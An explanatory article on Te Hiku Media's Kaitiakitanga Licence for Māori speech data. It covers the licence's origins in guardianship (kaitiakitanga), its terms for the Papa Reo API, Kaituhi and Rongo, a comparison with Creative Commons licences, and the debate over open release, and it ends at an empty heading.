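# The Kaitiakitanga Licence: Te Hiku Media's terms for the use of Māori language data

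## What is the Kaitiakitanga Licence, and why did Te Hiku Media write it?

The Kaitiakitanga Licence sets the terms on which Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, lets others use its recordings of spoken Māori and the software it has built from them. Te Hiku wrote the licence because it had promised the speakers that it would look after the recordings as a guardian, and because it expected outsiders with more money and engineers to gain the most if anyone could take the data.

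### A radio station and its language

Te Hiku Media started on 10 December 1990 as a tribal radio station in the small town of Kaitaia. It is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, still appears in the licence. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku's 2022 *MAI Journal* article about its own work, gives the organisation's mission as nurturing and spreading the Far North form of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Elders and other native speakers confirmed that mission at a meeting in May 2013.

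The language needed reviving because the colonial state had worked to get rid of it. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), a feature on Te Hiku, traces the decline to the Native Schools Act of 1867, which required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Schools shamed and beat pupils who spoke te reo. Māori migration to the cities later broke up the communities that had kept the language going, and within a generation the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12%. Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987, and the government began funding iwi radio three years later.

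Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona run the technical side of Te Hiku Media's work. Jones, the chief executive, belongs to Te Aupōuri and Ngāi Takoto. Mahelona, the chief technology officer, is a native Hawaiian who trained in engineering. When companies such as the language-learning firm Duolingo later sought Māori speech data, Jones objected that the buyers were "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths" and would sell it back as a service. Taken literally, the charge is too broad, since Duolingo had no part in the schools of 1867, but it explains why Te Hiku treats the question of who controls language data as a continuation of a much older one about land and language.

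### What a kaitiaki does

Kaitiakitanga is usually translated as "guardianship". Te Hiku relies on the scholar Merata Kawharu for the term's meaning, and *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* quotes her at length. The root, *tiaki*, means to care for, guard, protect, keep watch over or shelter. The prefix *kai-* turns a verb into a noun for the person who does it, so a kaitiaki is a guardian or caretaker, and kaitiakitanga is the practice and duty of being one.

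The English word leaves out the ties that make someone the right guardian. According to Kawharu, a person is kaitiaki of something because of an ancestral association with it, and their descendants inherit both the rights and the responsibilities. Kaitiakitanga therefore concerns relationships across time that connect the living with gods and ancestors. Te Hiku applies this to its own archive, which holds, for example, a recording of Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century. Caring for that tape as kaitiaki means taking account of the speaker, her whakapapa (genealogy) and her family's relationship with the station, and anyone who handles the data is supposed to know about all of these.

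Since the Resource Management Act of 1991, a planning and environmental law, many New Zealanders have understood kaitiakitanga more narrowly, often as a term for conservation. Te Hiku rejects that limit and argues that the word cannot be confined to any single context. Kawharu was writing about resource management, and Te Hiku itself extended the idea from rivers and land to data. The extension is a small one, because her account centres on descent and obligation, and a recorded voice has a clearer line of descent than most natural resources do.

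A few other Māori terms recur in the licence and in the arguments about it. A taonga is a treasure, tangible or intangible, and te reo Māori is recognised as one. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, also calls data "a living taonga". Tikanga are Māori customs and protocols, including the rules for deciding what is proper, and Te Hiku decides by tikanga who may use its data. Mana is authority and standing, which belongs to people and also to what comes from them.

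Māori data sovereignty is the claim that Māori should govern the collection, use and sharing of data from or about Māori. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works on data for a national forum of iwi leaders, distinguished it from the ordinary use of "data sovereignty" in a talk included in Hazel and Martin's *Māori Data Futures Hui* (2019), the report of a meeting (*hui*) on Māori data. The term ordinarily means that data is subject to the laws of the country that stores it. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, a nation, including a tribal one, keeps the right to govern its data wherever it is stored. Though the phrase is recent, it addresses an old grievance. Tahu Kukutai, a co-founder of Te Mana Raraunga, told the Pulitzer Center that early colonial censuses counted tribal numbers to measure how well assimilation was going.

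### The decision about YouTube

The licence grew out of a problem with hosting recordings online. Over more than twenty years of broadcasting, Te Hiku had built up a large archive of native speakers, and Jones wanted to put it on a website for the members of the five iwi, 84% of whom live outside the Far North. The tribes gave their permission. It would have been easy to set up a WordPress site and host the recordings on YouTube, but Jones and Mahelona told the 2019 meeting that they dropped the idea once they saw that YouTube would acquire rights over the taonga. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that uploading material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it. Te Hiku reasoned that this could include training machine-learning systems that Google then sells.

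So Te Hiku built its own platform, the Whare Kōrero ("house of information"), and launched it in November 2014. In an early account for the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini, Mahelona described recordings that had yet to be digitised and asked, "Can you imagine uploading those tāonga to SoundCloud or Youtube? Neither can we."

Te Hiku was still happy to use the big platforms to find its audience, as long as it hosted the recordings itself. It kept a Facebook page and would soon use Facebook to recruit volunteers.

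### An archive too slow to transcribe

Learners could make little use of the online audio without transcripts. Te Hiku wanted them to read along with an elder's words and look up the local idioms. In 2016 Jones also began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties, which added more recordings to transcribe. Volunteer university students found it extremely hard to transcribe the recordings by hand, and few people knew the language well enough to do better. The station's staff then had to check everything the students produced.

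Mahelona turned to speech recognition, but a program learns to recognise speech from recordings that someone has already transcribed, and Te Hiku wanted the program because it had so few people who could transcribe. Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the chief operating officer, decided to have volunteers read aloud sentences that Te Hiku supplied, so that every recording would already have a transcript. Many learners can read a Māori sentence aloud even if they could not transcribe it.

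Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori digital technology, funded the work. Waatea News' *Computers being taught te reo* reported in November 2017 that Jones had presented the plan at an internet conference in Auckland. The public campaign, Kōrero Māori, began in February 2018. Its website gave volunteers one sentence at a time to read aloud, play back and save. Other visitors rated the pronunciation with a thumbs up or down, and language experts listened as a second check. Collins's *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori* (2018) reported that the first days brought 400 new users but only one hour of speech, and that Mahelona thought a good model would need about 200 hours.

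The total had reached 33 hours by 8 March, when the public broadcaster RNZ published *Siri, kei te pēhea te āhua o te rangi?* (2018). Te Hiku then held a contest. It wrote to every Māori community group it could find, from kapa haka (performing arts) troupes to canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases. Jones and Mahelona said in 2019 that Te Hiku collected 316 hours in ten days. The Pulitzer Center gives a figure of 310 hours, in about 200,000 recordings from about 2,500 people, an average of between five and six seconds per recording and just over seven minutes per person.

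The famous ten days were a burst within a longer campaign that began slowly, but they were enough for Te Hiku to train a recogniser on DeepSpeech, an open-source system from the Mozilla Foundation. The recogniser had a word error rate of 14%, or about one word wrong in seven. In their keynote abstract *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) called it the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori. Te Hiku used it on the archive that had prompted the project.

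### The promise to contributors

Jones and Mahelona attributed the speed of the collection to trust. They had told people what data they needed and said that "we will be kaitiaki of that", and people believed them. The station had spent years earning that trust by visiting the 47 marae (communal meeting grounds) of its region and asking for a mandate before it acted. Komene remembered the promise as "We look after it, but you still own your audio."

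It is hard to say how much of the 316 hours to credit to the promise. A social media campaign helped, and the cash prize and competition between teams may also have motivated people. But the prize went to a single group, and most contributors could expect nothing from it. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project after hearing of it on social media, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it.

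Te Hiku still had to keep its promise to the speakers after it had collected the recordings. Speech researchers commonly publish datasets so that others can build on them, and Te Hiku had just built on other people's open software. But if it published the recordings without conditions, companies that had promised the speakers nothing could use them. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), a study of public participation in AI, describes Te Hiku's reasoning that sharing the data would invite commercial developers with no connection to the language to shape its future. In the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, the version of the licence for its transcription service, Te Hiku Media adds that most Māori lack the means to profit from tools and data that are free to all, so simple openness would let others colonise them again, digitally.

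Te Hiku needed a way to pass its own obligations on to anyone else who handled the data. A licence could do that, at least in theory.

### When the licence first appeared

Te Hiku had written a licence by about autumn 2018, some months after the collection. The notice for *Kōrero Māori*, a seminar at the University of Cambridge, mentions "our Kaitiakitanga License", describes it as a formal statement of the organisation's cultural practices, and links to its text in one of Te Hiku's public code repositories. The notice is undated, but the page lists it beside other talks from the university's autumn term of 2018.

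The Service Innovation Lab, a government team in the Department of Internal Affairs that worked on improving public services, took up the licence soon afterwards. The Lab normally published its code and reports under open licences, which let anyone reuse them, but it made an exception for material derived from mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge and ways of knowing). In *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, it announced that it had asked Te Hiku for permission to use the Kaitiakitanga Licence and would make it the default for such content. It also planned to embed the terms in each image, report or video so that nobody could lose them by accident.

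The Lab's announcement is also undated, but related posts suggest when it appeared. In the Lab's list of *Blog Posts*, it is next to an entry dated 15 November 2018. (The list gives 7 December 2021 for the announcement itself, which looks like the date of a later edit.) In the announcement, the Lab promised a follow-up on renting and the Māori idea of home. That follow-up, *Mate Kāinga Tahi*, promised a full research report "in the near future", and the Lab's summary of the report, *Renting a Property* (2019), came out on 28 January 2019. The Lab therefore most likely adopted the licence between mid-November 2018 and late January 2019.

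By April 2022 the Lab had also used the licence, but for its own cultural content and not as a condition of access to Te Hiku's recordings. The Pulitzer Center feature is therefore wrong that only Te Hiku had used it by then.

### "Who owns this data?"

In March 2019 Te Hiku co-hosted the second Māori Data Futures meeting at Te Aurere, near Kaitaia, at the home of the navigator and canoe builder Sir Hekenukumai Busby. The meeting was about intellectual property. After Jones and Mahelona told the story of the 316 hours, someone asked them, "Who owns this data?"

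In another piece for Te Pūnaha Matatini, on the internships that led to Kōrero Māori, Mahelona had already wondered who owns the data that people give to a machine, and who owns the machines. Hazel and Martin report that the answer given at Te Aurere began by distinguishing Western ownership from Indigenous guardianship. The rest of the answer was that Te Hiku had not talked much about owning the data, but it lived in the Western world, and "if we don't own it, how can we secure the benefits of it?"

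The licence was at least a couple of months old by then, so inexperience doesn't explain this. A guardian who disclaims ownership gives up the clearest ground for refusing a company or charging it a fee, because intellectual property law mainly concerns the rights of owners. But claiming ownership comes close to breaking the promise that Komene remembered. The benefits also mattered to people in the room. One participant, speaking of "our radio station", said average income in the district was $21,000 a year and people there were very protective of any future gains.

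The scholar Mānuka Hēnare made a case for looser control in his foreword to the report of the same meeting. He suggested that people who cling to something tend to lose it, and that wide use might be the best defence of Māori data. He gave the example of the meeting's host, who had protected his knowledge of the stars and the sea by sharing it. Te Hiku accepts part of this argument. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* it warns that people who lock knowledge away from exploiters may also keep it from their own descendants.

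Te Hiku responded by keeping the recordings in its care, which it says does not make it their owner, and using tikanga to decide who may use them and for whose benefit. It calls the licence a "living license" that is still a work in progress, and hopes it will let Indigenous peoples keep their mana over data within what it calls "a Western construct".

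## What do the licence's terms say?

The Kaitiakitanga Licence is a set of short texts that share a preamble. Te Hiku keeps them in a public code repository. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), a web page for people who ask about the licence, directs them there for the "License and its variants". There is a general version, plus versions for the Papa Reo API (which lets other software use Te Hiku's speech and language models online), the transcription service Kaituhi, the pronunciation app Rongo and the iwi media app Whare Kōrero. The API version is 39 lines long, including blank lines.

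The preamble explains the word *kaitiaki*, argues against opening everything to everyone, and calls the licence a work in progress. A short list of terms follows, most of which specify who is kaitiaki of what. Te Hiku always remains kaitiaki of its tools, but the kaitiaki of the data people put into them depends on the tool.

### The Papa Reo API

The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the API version of Te Hiku Media's licence, is for developers who want to build Te Hiku's speech recognition into their own software. It covers the data, the models trained on it and the tools built from those models. Covering the models matters because a company with access to a good model has little need for the recordings used to train it. Developers may get access if their intentions fit tikanga and Māori values, so Te Hiku must know their plans before it decides.

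Te Hiku remains kaitiaki of the API and prohibits some uses of it. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists these as surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech), mining Māori data, and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Kukutai adds that anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools in these ways. Reading the licence online therefore does not give a developer permission to use the API.

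The bans on surveillance and tracking protect speakers, because transcription software makes it easy to search hours of recorded Māori, which once took a fluent listener. The bans on corpora and mining also protect Te Hiku's own position. Without them, a company with a thousand hours of Māori radio could run the recordings through the API, keep the transcripts and train a rival model on them, without recruiting volunteers as Te Hiku had to in 2018.

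The last item on the list is much vaguer. Te Hiku's web page links to a set of principles from the network Te Mana Raraunga. The network's aims are general. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* summarises its charter, whose aims include involving Māori in the governance of data repositories and supporting Māori digital businesses. A developer who wanted to caption Māori videos for a foreign streaming service couldn't tell from aims like these whether Te Hiku would approve, and would have to ask. Kukutai's list doesn't include making money, though, so commercial use seems possible in principle.

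Te Hiku claims much less over data that other people send through the API. Whoever was kaitiaki of a recording before submitting it remains so afterwards. They may make it available for improving the API if the tikanga of that data allows, but Te Hiku Media reserves no general right to train on its users' audio. It had objected to a similar right in Google's terms.

### Kaituhi

Kaituhi is a service that transcribes audio. It runs on the Papa Reo API, and Te Hiku upholds the API's licence, so both sets of terms apply to Kaituhi's users. Te Hiku is kaitiaki of the service, and whoever uploads a file remains kaitiaki of that file. Uploaders may share the file with others in their organisation or "Workspace", according to the tikanga of that data. The terms also forbid rival developers from using the service to create "Māori data sets and natural language processing models".

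That ban is hard to apply as written. An iwi station that transcribes thirty years of its own broadcasts creates a Māori data set in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and Te Hiku developed its speech recognition to transcribe this kind of archive. Te Hiku presumably means data sets for training models. But the sentence joins data sets and models with "and", so it is unclear whether a data set alone would break the rule.

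The Kaituhi terms also extend the meaning of *kaitiaki* (guardian). In Merata Kawharu's account, people become kaitiaki through descent and ancestral association. On Kaituhi, the kaitiaki is whoever uploaded the file. The uploader will often be kaitiaki in Kawharu's sense too, as when a family uploads a tape of its grandmother. But a journalist who uploaded an interview with the same woman would also count as its kaitiaki under the licence. Te Hiku relies on uploaders to know the tikanga of what they upload, and the terms have no clause for a family that objects.

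### Rongo

Learners use the Rongo app to practise their pronunciation. The app runs the Papa Reo API on the phone, so it can score a recording without sending it anywhere. Te Hiku Media promises not to collect recordings or information about them unless the user explicitly shares them. Users who share their recordings "assign" Te Hiku as kaitiaki of the recordings, the model's scores and the users' progress in the app.

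The API and Kaituhi versions mainly restrict the user, while most of the Rongo version concerns what Te Hiku may do. Te Hiku may use shared recordings for Māori-led research on pronunciation and to improve its services and models, "including but not limited to" the models for pronunciation and speech recognition. In return, it limits itself to purposes that fit the values and tikanga of the licence and help to revitalise, preserve and promote te reo Māori. Under these terms, it could use the recordings to develop a synthetic Māori voice for learners, but it would struggle to justify using them to target advertising. The terms make no provision for users who want a shared recording back.

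### The same sentence in Rongo and in Kaituhi

When a learner reads a Māori sentence aloud into Rongo, the phone detects the speech and scores the pronunciation. Te Hiku has not received any data at this point, so it is not yet kaitiaki (guardian) of any. If the learner chooses to share the recording, Te Hiku becomes kaitiaki of the audio and the score, and may train its next pronunciation model on them.

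If the learner instead reads the same sentence into an ordinary voice recorder and uploads the file to Kaituhi for a transcript, the audio goes to Te Hiku's service straight away. The learner remains kaitiaki of the recording, and Te Hiku may use it to improve the models only if the learner makes it available for that purpose.

The difference makes sense because a learner who shares from Rongo is making a donation, much like reading sentences for the Kōrero Māori campaign, while one who uploads to Kaituhi is requesting a service. In both cases, who looks after the data does not depend on where it is stored.

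It is less certain who owns the transcript. The Rongo terms expressly include what the model produces, such as scores. The Kaituhi terms have no equivalent, but the phrase "all data in Kaituhi" probably includes the transcript, which would then belong to the uploader.

### The general version and Whare Kōrero

The general version of the licence covers data Te Hiku has collected or that people have entrusted to it, and the tools it makes from that data. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku manages these under tikanga, any use must respect the mana of the people the data comes from, and any benefit goes back to the source. Te Hiku will not release Māori data openly, but outsiders can ask for access.

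Whare Kōrero was first the name of Te Hiku's own website. In 2021 Te Hiku released an app of the same name, which brought together the country's iwi stations, then 21 in number. Kukutai mentions a separate Kaitiakitanga licence for the app. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, each station has total control over which of its material people can reach and how, so Te Hiku can provide the platform without controlling what other stations put on it. Peter-Lucas Jones, speaking as chair of the Māori radio network, told RNZ (2021) that the stations could share their content "knowing that we maintain kaitiakitanga over the data". The app tracks no personal information about its users.

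### What "living" means for a user

Te Hiku has reworded the preamble. In the version quoted in its 2022 article, it acknowledges the importance of "open source technology" and warns against "open sourcing our data and knowledge". In the API and Rongo versions, it refers instead to "publicly accessible tools and data" and declines to open "our tools, data and knowledge".

The addition of tools is the more important change. A company can let everyone use an API while keeping the code behind it secret, so "open source" no longer described the choice that Te Hiku faced. The new wording also avoids criticising open-source software in general, which Te Hiku uses and sometimes publishes, as it did with its recording app for the Kōrero Māori campaign.

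The sentence about future changes also differs. In the 2022 quotation, the licence will evolve "as we see fit". In the API version, Te Hiku will change it "as necessary" to secure a good future for Māori and other Indigenous peoples. The Kaituhi version combines the newer language about public access with the older "as we see fit", so Te Hiku may have written it between the other two or only partly updated it. The newer phrase gives a reason for changes, but Te Hiku still decides what is necessary.

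The licence's terms can change after someone has started relying on them. A company that builds a Māori voice assistant on the API has no guarantee that it will be told before a change or that the original terms will continue to apply to it. Each version links to its revision history, so the company can see afterwards what Te Hiku changed. A cautious company would ask for the signed agreement to fix the terms for a period.

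People who shared recordings through Rongo because Te Hiku promised to use them for the language also have to trust it to keep that promise when it revises the licence. Members of the five Far North iwi have some influence over Te Hiku because it belongs to them collectively, but Rongo users from other parts of the country don't have that influence.

### Missing clauses

The API, Kaituhi and Rongo versions have no clause on how long a permission lasts, how either side can end it, who is liable if something goes wrong, which country's law governs it or how to settle a dispute. They also contain nothing about fees. The signed API agreement may cover some of this, but Rongo and Kaituhi users have only the short text.

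The licence also defines tikanga only as "customs and protocols", although most of the important questions depend on it. Customs vary between iwi and between hapū, the kinship groups within them. Te Hiku allows for this by referring to "the tikanga associated with that data", which works if the people involved know that tikanga or know whom to ask, but an outside company usually won't.

The terms are brief for a reason. Te Hiku Media wants to judge each request by who is asking and why, and a complete list of conditions would let a stranger meet all of them without ever dealing with the community. But applicants have no deadline to hold Te Hiku to, and its team is small. In the October 2023 update of its web page, Te Hiku said it could not respond to every request and would prioritise those from Indigenous communities and from people committed to helping them revitalise their language and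 culture. For other applicants, getting no reply has much the same effect as a refusal, except that they receive no reasons they could respond to.

### Who may use the licence text itself

Te Hiku also controls the text of the licence. In the Kaituhi and Rongo versions, it asserts copyright over every version in the repository and tells readers that they "may not take and/or use this license" without its approval. Te Hiku is using copyright, an ordinary owner's right, to protect a text that replaces ownership with guardianship. If another community copied the licence unchanged, it would give authority to the wrong people, because the text names Te Hiku as kaitiaki and relies on Te Hiku's tikanga. Te Hiku's web page links to a practical guide for communities that want to write their own licence.

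The Service Innovation Lab, the government team that made the licence its default for cultural content, did get approval. For its other work, it usually chose the MIT licence for code and a Creative Commons attribution licence for content. The person responsible for developing a piece of content was to decide, in line with tikanga, whether it was mātauranga Māori and so came under the policy. The lab planned to keep such material in a separate folder, with a notice that it came from the knowledge of iwi, hapū and whānau (families) and that restrictions applied. In the notice, the lab also asked readers to report any misuse.

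The Lab's first example, which concerned kāinga (home), shows how awkward a borrowed licence can be. The work grew out of a study of landlords and tenants in mid-2018, according to the Service Innovation Lab's *Discovery using Māori lens overturns key assumption on renting a property*. The Lab built its post on kāinga around a saying that Tamamutu of Ngāti Tūwharetoa had used about 200 years earlier to describe the iwi's ability to survive. Any kaitiaki of that saying would presumably be Ngāti Tūwharetoa, which is not one of the five iwi behind Te Hiku. Anyone wanting to reuse the Lab's material would have had to work out whether to ask the Lab, Te Hiku or Ngāti Tūwharetoa.

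The Service Innovation Lab stopped using the licence when it closed on 30 June 2020. The Department of Internal Affairs' *DIA's Service Innovation Lab closes* explained that the agencies leading each project had taken over its work. The Lab added in its own notice that some of the team continued their work within the department and that the remaining work stopped. Neither notice names anyone to look after the cultural content or answer requests for it.

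The other outside use is a database of text. In *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database*, James, Shields and colleagues (2022) took transcripts of New Zealand's parliamentary debates from 2003 to 2018, about 66 million words, and labelled the words by language. Such labels can be used to train software to detect when a speaker switches between Māori and English. The researchers labelled much of the text with simple rules, since a word containing *b* or *s* cannot be Māori. But words such as *kite* and *home* exist in both languages, and the researchers had to correct many labels by hand. The labelling took six months. Jones and Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku co-wrote the paper, and the team offers the database to other researchers on request under the Kaitiakitanga Licence.

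This collection is very different from recordings of elders. Parliament publishes its debates publicly, and 95.5% of the words in the collection are English and 1.3% are Māori. James and colleagues write that Māori had shared all of the study's data with them on trust, which is an odd description of a public record. Here the licence mostly protects the labels and the work that went into them, since an applicant who was turned down could download the same debates and start again. The guardian is also different, because the researchers, most of them at the University of Auckland, describe themselves as the kaitiaki of the data.

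The team planned to add new debates every five years, so it intended to keep using the licence. It is unclear whether the team has added any or still supplies copies.

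## How does it differ from CC0, and how is it meant to keep benefit with Māori?

An open licence gives everyone the same permission in advance, so whoever releases a dataset doesn't need to know who uses it. Under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, Te Hiku considers each applicant separately. It accepts the extra work because it expects that giving everyone the same permission would benefit some people far more than others.

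### Four sets of terms

The non-profit Creative Commons publishes the other three sets of terms compared here. With CC0, a rights holder gives up copyright as far as the law allows. CC BY lets people use a work for any purpose as long as they credit its creators. CC BY-NC also requires credit but rules out commercial use, so it doesn't meet any standard definition of an open licence, as *CANDOR* (2026) points out in a study of speech datasets.

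| | CC0 | CC BY | CC BY-NC | Kaitiakitanga Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone with a non-commercial purpose | Applicants Te Hiku approves |
| Permission needed | No | No | Only for commercial use | Yes, case by case |
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Only with separate permission | Possible if Te Hiku agrees |
| Duties to the source community | None | Credit to the creators | Credit to the creators | Respect for the mana of the source, and benefit returned to it |
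| Can access be withdrawn? | No | Only from users who break the terms | Only from users who break the terms | The published texts don't say; a signed agreement may |

Suppose a foreign company wants to train and sell a Māori speech recogniser using a 300-hour dataset, about as much speech as Te Hiku collected in its ten-day contest. Under CC0, the company could use the recordings without naming the source, though *A Realistic Guide to Making Data Available Alongside Code to Improve Reproducibility* (2020) recommends naming it as good practice. Under CC BY, the company would have to name the creators, link to the licence and say what it changed. A few lines on a website would probably be enough, and the speakers would get no money.

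Under CC BY-NC, the company would need separate permission for commercial use, which the rights holder could refuse or charge for. Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, uses this arrangement for its own material, according to Tupu.nz's *Copyright* page. But the non-commercial condition restricts commercial use by anyone, Māori or not. A foreign university could use all 300 hours non-commercially without speaking to anyone Māori, while a Māori start-up in Kaitaia would need the same permission as the foreign company.

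Under the Kaitiakitanga Licence, all three would have to explain their plans to Te Hiku. Te Hiku could refuse the company, or ask it for payment or a share in the product. It could also approve the start-up and refuse the company, even if both wanted the same data for the same purpose. CC0 and CC BY don't allow that choice, and Creative Commons accepts that its licences can't prevent extractive reuse of material once it is open.

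### Why Te Hiku stayed out of Common Voice

Common Voice is Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech in many languages. Volunteers read sentences aloud, as they did for Te Hiku, and Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0. Although Te Hiku already relied on Mozilla's DeepSpeech software, it kept its recordings on its own platform instead of adding them to Common Voice.

Te Hiku gave some practical reasons in a post in the Mozilla forum thread *Mozilla Voice STT in the Wild!*. It had started its collection website at about the same time as Common Voice, using a web framework its developer already knew. Its own site also let it record whether a speaker was native and whether the pronunciation was correct. Te Hiku also objected on principle, saying that it is often more appropriate for Indigenous language data to stay with the community than to enter the public domain. In the same post,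 it thanked Mozilla for DeepSpeech and praised the community around Common Voice.

In 2022, Keoni Mahelona's slides for Te Hiku Media compared taking artefacts for museums in the eighteenth century with taking data for Common Voice in the twenty-first. The comparison is unfair to volunteers who choose to record for Common Voice. It would fit better if Te Hiku had handed over recordings that people had made on the understanding that it would look after them. After a CC0 release, neither Te Hiku nor the speakers could have got them back.

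Since October 2025, the Mozilla Foundation has offered Common Voice only through Mozilla Data Collective, where developers must create an account and accept *Terms of Service* that apply to anyone who uses the platform or a dataset from it. Common Voice still had a CC0 label when the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *MCV (Common Voice)* entry was last evaluated, in March 2025, and Mozilla Data Collective also describes it as a CC0 public dataset. Mozilla thus requires developers to accept a contract to get data that carries almost no copyright restrictions, though it can't withdraw the CC0 permission from copies people already have.

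The new platform also lets communities sell their datasets and set their own terms, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). Te Hiku could now, in principle, share data through Mozilla without accepting CC0.

### The argument against open release

Te Hiku argues that free data is worth most to those who already have the computers, engineers and money needed to turn 300 hours of speech into a product. In *NOODL*, a report on an African data licence, Tarkowski (2026) compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational company. An open licence gives both the same terms, but only the company can quickly turn the data into a commercial product.

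In the licence's preamble, Te Hiku Media argues that colonisation has held back the ability of Māori to "grow, develop, and innovate", which helps explain why it expects most Māori to gain little from free data. If its argument is right, open release gives most of the gain to outsiders, who may then sell the language back to Māori. Mahelona told ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, that companies with access to the data "will definitely profit from it". ITU also reports that a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings shortly after Te Hiku developed its first Kōrero Māori app.

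The argument is still current. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reported in November that the technologist Amber Craig had warned against giving data to companies that "don't care about us", because the data's value would leave the community.

The tragedy of the commons, which Mahelona's slides mention, is a weak comparison because too many herders can ruin a shared pasture, but copying data doesn't use it up. Te Hiku would still have its recordings however many companies trained on them, so a company could only make it worse off by taking something else, such as its customers or funding. Tarkowski explains that a rich company can do this by combining open data with its own, releasing a better product first and crowding local developers out of the market. This seems plausible for te reo Māori, which has a small market that may not support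 many competing products. Mahelona's other comparison, with governments that took Indigenous land for national parks and called it a public good, works better because it concerns control.

Te Hiku's history is a partial counterexample to the first step. The tribal radio station used free software from Mozilla to build a speech recogniser that, according to its forum post, it could keep online for about US$1,000 a month. But Te Hiku had a government grant and capable engineers, which many Māori organisations lack.

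### How the benefit is meant to return

Te Hiku plans to control access so that Māori have the first chance to build on the data, to have Māori-led teams make the tools, and to reinvest the returns in the language. There is good evidence for the tools, since Mahelona's 2022 slides list a fast speech recogniser, pronunciation feedback that runs on the user's device, synthetic Māori speech, and software that labels names and parts of speech.

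By the time of the forum post, the recogniser's word error rate had fallen from 14% to about 10%, and Te Hiku was using it to speed up the transcription of native speakers. People who gave recordings have therefore helped to open up the archive. An IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026) gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

It is harder to credit the licence with this. Te Hiku could have published the recordings and built the same tools, though it might have attracted fewer contributors and faced stronger competitors. The slides also report $15 million in funding, but that isn't licensing income, and they give no figure for licence fees. Returning commercial profits to the language is a stated aim, but the published terms don't currently commit Te Hiku to spending licensing income in any particular way.

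The Spectrum article says the licence allows use of the data only for the benefit of Māori. That is stricter than the API terms, under which a foreign company could profit if Te Hiku was satisfied with its plans.

### Who loses when the data is closed?

Restricting data slows research, including research by people the restrictions are meant to help. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye et al., 2025), a paper on South African speech data, observes that restricted datasets are hard to obtain, particularly for researchers in poorer countries. Māori developers outside Te Hiku face a similar obstacle. They can apply to use its models through the API, but to train a different kind of model they need the recordings, which require Te Hiku's consent.

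Te Hiku replies that it puts requests from Indigenous communities first. A stronger reply is that without a licence like this, some communities would release nothing. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of the African language Oshiwambo, with English translations. The project never released them because it had no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them.

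Asking for permission is also normal in some areas of speech research. *CANDOR* brings together recordings of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to understand. Of its hours of dysarthric speech, 8% are under open licences, while 81% are under signed agreements or research-only conditions that forbid redistribution. The team went ahead with the work but had to deal with 24 types of licence across the whole collection.

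Another objection is that one guardian decides for many iwi. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi in the Far North, but in 2018 it invited Māori groups from all over the country to contribute. Science for Technological Innovation's *Māori Data* recommends that "appropriate Māori representatives" grant access according to the intended use and its benefit for Māori. Te Hiku applies much the same test, but a speaker from the South Island might not choose a broadcaster in Kaitaia as the appropriate representative. The choice matters because dialects differ. According to 1News' *'What is real?* (2025), *whakarongo*, "to listen", is *hakarongo* in the Ngāpuhi dialect of the north and *whakaroko* in the Ngāi Tahu dialect of the south.

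Te Hiku can answer that it leaves API users and the Whare Kōrero stations in charge of their own material, but it is still the only guardian of the recordings it collected in 2018.

Mānuka Hēnare raised a deeper objection when he suggested that wide use might be the best defence of Māori data. But his example, Sir Hekenukumai Busby, only partly supports open release. A navigator who teaches students knows them and can judge whether they are ready, whereas a CC0 release lets strangers use the data. Te Hiku also wants people to use the language widely, and Mahelona's slides list making Indigenous languages "more ubiquitous" as a goal, but Te Hiku is trying to do this while keeping control of the recordings.

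That may be difficult if most people talk to devices made by the companies Te Hiku doesn't want to supply. If those devices work badly or not at all in Māori, families will have another reason to speak English to them. Hēnare's point is strongest here, and Te Hiku's tools address it only if people can use them where they already use English.

Companies and others may also have the data already. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and technology, told Te Ao Māori News (2025) that "the corporates, everyone's had our language". ChatGPT writes fluent Māori in the standard form taught in schools. Withholding good recordings of native speakers and local dialects can still matter, since these are much scarcer than text, but it can't give Māori developers a head start in everything.

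### Licences that set the price in advance

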